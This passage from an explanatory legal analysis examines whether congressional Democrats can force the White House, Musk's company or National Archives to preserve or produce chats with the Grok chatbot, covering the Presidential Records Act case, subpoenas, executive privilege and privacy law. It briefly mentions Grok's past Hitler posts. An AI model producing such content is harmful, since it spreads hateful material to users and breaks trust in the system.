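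Whoever loses can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Johnson (2026) raises that possibility in *Do Americans own the president's papers?* and notes that the Court leans conservative. Its majority has often taken a broad view of presidential power, so the doubts of three appeals judges don't guarantee that the Act will survive.

### What happens to the chats

A final decision would affect some chats much more than others. The table assumes that each chat is about official business and that a copy exists.

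| Chat | If the challengers win | If the government wins outright |
|---|---|---|
| An aide's, on a White House account | The aide must keep it, and the National Archives receives it when Trump leaves office | White House policy decides, and Trump can change the policy |
| An aide's, on a personal phone | The aide must keep it | Warrington's April policy makes no provision for saving it |
| Trump's, with a copy sent to an aide | The aide must keep the copy | Trump owns it and can order its destruction |
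| Trump's, shown to nobody | Trump must keep it, but the order doesn't cover him | Trump owns it and can delete it or take it home |
| A Pentagon analyst's | The Federal Records Act applies | The Federal Records Act still applies |

The appeals court could also cancel the order on narrower grounds, for example by finding that the historians had no right to sue. The Act would then remain law, but no court order would require the White House to follow it, and the White House would continue to treat it as void. For the chats, the effect would be close to that of a government victory until someone else sued successfully.

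Neither outcome would force Musk's company to keep its own copy, because the Act requires the president and his staff, not vendors, to preserve records.

The White House says it preserves "all required records". For staff, "required" has had a fairly clear legal meaning since May 26, because Bates ordered them to follow the whole Act. If an aide used Grok for official work in October, OLC's opinion didn't justify deleting the chat. The assurance is much weaker for Trump's own chats, because under OLC's opinion the Act doesn't require him to keep anything.

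The session with Musk took place about four months before Gaiser wrote his opinion. American Oversight points out that in 2025 the administration was still acknowledging in court that the Act applied to White House offices. If anyone deleted an official record of the session that winter, they did so while the White House still accepted the law. That timing may not matter if the government wins, because if Congress had no power to pass the Act, it was already invalid in December 2025.

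## Can the lawmakers compel an answer?

Raskin and Garcia could not compel an answer when they wrote, because House committees act by majority vote and Republicans held the majority. Democrats take over in January 2027. As chairmen, they would have a fair chance of getting the White House's AI contracts and record-keeping rules. If Trump is willing to fight in court, he could probably keep his own chats from them until he leaves office in January 2029.

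### After the letter

The deadline for the briefing passed on November 11, and by early December no news outlet appears to have reported a reply, a briefing or a refusal. The only known response is still the unnamed official's assurance that the White House keeps "all required records". The White House's top lawyer wrote to Democrats twice in November, but about their investigations in general.

Garcia responded to the election results by telling Trump's officials to "lawyer up". On November 9, White House counsel Will Scharf, David Warrington's successor, replied with a warning that the investigations Democrats were planning "may cross the line into blatant criminality", according to Vladeck (2026), in *264. Congressional Oversight Isn't a Crime*. Garcia answered on the day the briefing was due. Skinner (2026), in *House Oversight Committee takes stand against Trump*, quotes him as saying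 that Trump seemed to have "something to hide" and that the committee "will not be deterred". Neither man is quoted as mentioning Grok.

The same day, Aaron Reitz, the US attorney for southern Texas, began sending preservation demands of his own to Garcia and four Democratic senators, citing two criminal civil rights laws. Vladeck, a law professor, calls the threats "as offensive as they are empty." The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from prosecution for legislative acts, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that issuing a subpoena is one of them.

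On November 18, Garcia asked a group of Trump's relatives, aides and allies to preserve their records. NPR's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026) lists four subjects, none of them AI: corruption in the Trump family, corporate corruption, misconduct at the Department of Homeland Security and the Epstein files. Stephen Miller, by then the White House chief of staff, could have ordered staff to save their AI chats, but Garcia's letter to him asked about immigration enforcement.

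Scharf responded that day in a letter to the senior Democrats on several committees. He wrote that they would not hold power until January, so officials did not have to honor their requests, which he said were meant to "harass and aggrandize". Gooding's *White House Rebuffs Robert Garcia, Democrats' Demands for Trump Circle Oversight* does not mention the Grok letter. But Scharf's reasoning would apply equally to it, so his response is the closest thing to an official answer.

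Scharf was largely right that officials did not have to answer. Whether they had to keep the chats is a separate question. The duty to preserve records comes from statutes and, for White House staff, from the court order of May 2026, so it doesn't depend on who asks.

### The election

Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their best result since 1992, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). ABC News' *Democrats take the House* (2026) projected that they would also control the Senate.

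Garcia is poised to chair the Oversight Committee, and his staff already call him the incoming chairman. Cortellessa reported before the vote that Raskin was in line to chair Judiciary. Neither man has the job yet. The party's members nominate the chairs and the new House approves them in January, but a ranking member usually becomes chairman when his party takes control.

### What a minority can do

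Members of the minority can ask for voluntary cooperation but generally can't issue subpoenas, according to the Congressional Research Service, as summarized in News Made Clear's *Democrats ask Trump agencies to preserve records as White House disputes demands* (2026). Their letters can still sound like orders. On November 19, Raskin wrote to FBI Director Kash Patel that he would "respectfully instruct" the bureau to preserve its records and "direct" it to look for deleted ones. A ranking member has no power to instruct the FBI, though the Federal Records Act already required most of what he wanted.

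That letter (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026) had an advantage over the letter about Grok because Raskin could attach a Signal chat between the FBI's top lawyer and an associate of Donald Trump Jr., apparently set to delete itself after a week. He said his committee had received reports of many such incidents. The minority can't subpoena documents, but someone inside the government can still give it copies. A screenshot of the Grok session from a White House aide could help Raskin and Garcia more than any request.

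Lawmakers also have less recourse than a party to a lawsuit if the other side deletes records. In September 2026, a federal judge found that Karen Evans, a former acting head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, had deleted Signal chats to keep them from her opponents in a lawsuit over staffing. The judge ordered that the lost messages be presumed unfavorable to the government. The Department of Homeland Security strongly disputed the finding. Nobody can impose a similar penalty on the White House if it ignores a letter from the minority party.

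The minority's strongest tool is the "seven-member rule", a 1928 law that lets any seven members of the Oversight Committee request information on matters within its jurisdiction. Executive agencies must supply it. Garcia could easily have found six colleagues to sign with him. But the law defines executive agencies as departments, government corporations and independent establishments, which probably excludes the president's closest staff. Seven Democrats could use the rule to ask the General Services Administration about its deal for Grok, but probably not to ask the White House about Trump's own use of it.

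The rule may be unenforceable even against an agency, because it remains unsettled whether seven members can sue. In 2017, Democrats used the rule to request documents on the lease of Trump's Washington hotel from the General Services Administration, and they sued when the agency refused. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2020 that they could bring the case. The Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling in 2023, but the Democrats then dropped the suit and the justices vacated the ruling.

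### What earlier letters produced

On October 29, 2025, Garcia and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wrote to the heads of X and Truth Social, Trump's social network. They asked both companies to preserve private messages, content and data belonging to members of the administration from January 20, 2025 onward, according to *Congressman Suhas Subramanyam and Ranking Member Robert Garcia Investigate Trump Administration's* (Office of Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, 2025). Trump had earlier posted a message to Attorney General Pam Bondi on Truth Social that he reportedly meant to send privately. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether it preserved the records.

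That request could matter more now. If Trump used Grok through his own X account in December 2025, the chat might count as "data belonging to" a member of the administration, which X had been asked to keep about a month earlier. But Garcia and Subramanyam were asking about private messages, and X could reasonably have read the request as limited to those. The request was also voluntary, and it probably wouldn't cover a chat on Musk's account, since he had left the government.

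The Oversight Democrats asked for more in their July 2025 letter to the General Services Administration. FedScoop reported that they wanted the agency's communications with xAI and the Defense Department, the full history of a code repository that the agency had taken offline, and the names and financial disclosures of everyone evaluating Grok. No public release of those records is known. Two months after the letter, the agency agreed to offer Grok across the government.

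In February 2026, six senators, including Adam Schiff and Dick Durbin, asked Hegseth about Grok's place in the Pentagon's networks (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Schiff Joins Ossoff, Colleagues to Launch Inquiry*, 2026). No public reply is known either. The fullest official account of how the military uses Grok came four months later, in a Pentagon official's sworn statement in the lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines. Reporters also learned more than the senators did, by obtaining internal material from the General Services Administration.

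Musk's company has been more forthcoming than the administration at least once. After Grok's Hitler posts, the company's head of legal affairs sent lawmakers a specific explanation of what had gone wrong. But the company had an embarrassing failure to explain and customers to reassure then, and it would have neither incentive if Congress asked about a private meeting between its owner and the president.

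### What a chair can do

House committees can subpoena documents or testimony, and most let the chairman issue subpoenas without a vote. Garcia could send one to the White House's director of information technology, an AI vendor or Musk. Knowingly destroying documents to obstruct a committee's inquiry is a federal crime, which gives a subpoena much more force than a preservation letter.

If someone defies a subpoena, the House can vote to hold them in contempt. Democrats hold 258 seats, so they could lose 40 of their own votes and still have a majority of the full House. Contempt of Congress is a misdemeanor that carries up to a year in jail, but the House can only refer the case to the US attorney for the District of Columbia, who works for the Justice Department. Under presidents of both parties, the department has declined to prosecute officials who withheld information because the president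 claimed executive privilege.

President Biden's Justice Department prosecuted Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former Trump advisers who defied subpoenas from the House committee investigating the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. Each served four months in prison. Trump's Justice Department is very unlikely to bring a similar case against his staff or Musk. But prosecutors generally have five years to file charges, so a witness who defied a subpoena in 2027 could still be charged under the next president.

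The House can also sue to enforce a subpoena. The D.C. Circuit has accepted that the House suffers a real injury when a witness refuses to appear, but it has not settled whether the House needs a statute authorizing such a suit. In theory, the House could also detain or fine a witness on its own authority, but Congress has not detained anyone that way since the 1930s.

A less dramatic option is for Congress to forbid the White House to spend money on chatbots that don't archive their conversations. Even with control of both chambers, Democrats would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. The condition would be easier to defend in a spending bill the president needs.

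### Executive privilege

If a committee subpoenaed the chats, Trump would probably first claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep certain communications confidential so that he and his advisers can speak frankly. The privilege isn't absolute. In 1974, the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to give his tapes to a prosecutor who needed them for a criminal trial. But that year, the D.C. Circuit refused to enforce a Senate committee's subpoena for some of the same tapes. It held that a committee must show that the evidence is "demonstrably critical" to its work, and the senators couldn't, partly because a House committee already had copies.

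A question about capturing Maduro fits the privilege well because the president was considering a military decision. Musk's presence weakens the claim because the D.C. Circuit has limited this form of privilege to the president and close White House advisers, including their staff, and Musk held no government post in December 2025. Executive branch lawyers have argued that presidents must also be able to consult outsiders in confidence, and the courts have not fully resolved the issue.

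Most of what Raskin and Garcia asked for in October concerns administration rather than advice to the president. They asked which chatbots the White House pays for, who saves the chats and whether a vendor may train on them. Trump could still tell his staff to refuse, but he would have a much weaker case than he would for withholding advice.

### The Mazars test

Executive privilege protects official communications. If Congress subpoenaed a president's personal papers, a court would apply the four considerations from *Trump v. Mazars*, the 2020 case over House subpoenas for Trump's financial records.

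The first is whether Congress's purpose justifies involving the president, or whether lawmakers could get the information elsewhere. If Garcia wanted the PRA's 20-day copying rule for private messages to cover chatbots too, he would need to know whether White House systems save chats, which the technology director could tell him. He would hardly need to know what Trump asked Grok about his legacy, and this is the biggest weakness in any demand for the chat itself.

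Judges also consider whether a subpoena is broader than it needs to be and how much it would burden the president. A subpoena for one conversation in December 2025 would be more likely to be upheld than one for every prompt from the president and his staff, which is roughly what the October letter asked Trump to preserve. Exporting a chat takes minutes, but lawyers would need far longer to remove classified or private material from a year of chats.

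The last consideration is evidence of a legislative purpose, which Democrats have made harder to show. *White House Counsel Shreds Robert Garcia's 'Lawyer Up' Campaign as 'Blatant Criminality'* (Barth, 2026), an article hostile to Garcia, quotes Scharf's argument from *Watkins v. United States*. In that 1957 case, the Supreme Court called investigations "indefensible" if lawmakers conduct them solely to punish people or promote themselves. Scharf could cite "lawyer up" and the line about a "Hitler-friendly chatbot" in court as evidence against a legislative purpose.

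He would still have to overcome another part of *Watkins*, where the Court said that bad motives alone don't invalidate an investigation that serves a legislative purpose. Garcia's staff seem to be aware of this. In *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Launches Document Preservation Letters* (2026), House Oversight Committee Democrats promise that his new investigations will "identify gaps in existing law". A draft bill on chatbot records would be better evidence of a legislative purpose than that promise.

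Trump couldn't easily use both defenses for the same question. If he called the hours of talk about his legacy personal, he would lose executive privilege for them and have to rely on *Mazars*. If he called them official, he would concede that they are presidential records, unless the courts strike down the Presidential Records Act.

### How long courts take

Even a strong subpoena might not produce anything before Trump leaves office. In four earlier disputes, the House waited between five months and more than seven years.

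| What the House wanted | First demand | End of the dispute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department records on "Fast and Furious", a failed gun-trafficking operation | October 2011 | Settlement in 2019 | More than 7 years |
| Trump's financial records from Mazars, his accounting firm | April 2019 | Settlement in September 2022 | About 3 years and 5 months |
| Testimony from Don McGahn, Trump's first White House counsel | April 2019 | He testified in June 2021 | About 2 years |
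| Trump's first-term records about January 6 | August 2021 | The Supreme Court refused to block their release in January 2022 | 5 months |

The January 6 committee got its records quickly because Trump had left office and Biden declined to support his claim of privilege. In 2027, Trump will be in office and will decide himself whether to claim privilege. If Garcia issued a subpoena in February 2027 and the case took as long as the one over McGahn, he would get an answer in early 2029. The subpoena would also expire when that Congress ended on January 3, 2029, so the next House would have to issue a new one.

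### Asking Musk's company instead

A committee could try to avoid a fight with the White House by demanding the log from SpaceXAI. Trump could still sue to block the demand, as he did when the House subpoenaed his accountants and banks, and the *Mazars* test would apply even though the company held the log. But if SpaceXAI refused to comply, it would have to defend that refusal, and it couldn't claim executive privilege on its own behalf.

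Privacy law might give the company that runs Grok a reason to refuse. The Stored Communications Act, from 1986, bars many companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from disclosing their contents, and a congressional subpoena isn't one of the listed exceptions. The law was written long before chatbots, and whether it covers them is unclear. It protects stored data only if the company may not read the contents for purposes beyond storage and processing. Grok's consumer terms let the company use chats for much more than that, so it might have less reason to refuse Congress.

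If the Act does apply, the account holder can consent to disclosure, so Musk could release the chat if it was on his account, though Trump's lawyers might try to stop him. The Act is also looser about records that don't reveal contents, such as the time and length of a session. A company may give those to anyone other than a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a department or agency, and Congress is arguably neither. The exact date alone would show whether Trump consulted Grok before or after the Justice Department finished its opinion on the raid.

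But the log may no longer exist by then. A subpoena in early 2027 would arrive more than a year after the session, and the company can erase deleted chats and inactive accounts sooner than that.

Even if the chat has been deleted, a committee could call Musk to testify about whose phone he and the president used, who typed and whether anyone saved a copy. He could object that the president's side of the conversation is privileged, but that objection would not cover questions about his own company's deletion practices.

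### When the PRA opens records to Congress

The Presidential Records Act requires presidential records to be available to either chamber of Congress, or to a committee for matters within its jurisdiction, if they contain information that the chamber or committee needs for its business and can't get elsewhere. The waiting periods for public access don't apply to these requests, but privilege claims can still block them.

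The route is of little use while Trump is in office, because the Act gives a sitting president exclusive control over access to his records. Unless the government won its appeal against the Act, a committee could ask the National Archives for the Grok chat as early as January 20, 2029, when the Archives takes custody of the records. The January 6 committee got the papers from Trump's first term this way. The next president would have a say in whether Trump's objections prevailed. The Archives could provide the chat only if the White House had a copy to give it.
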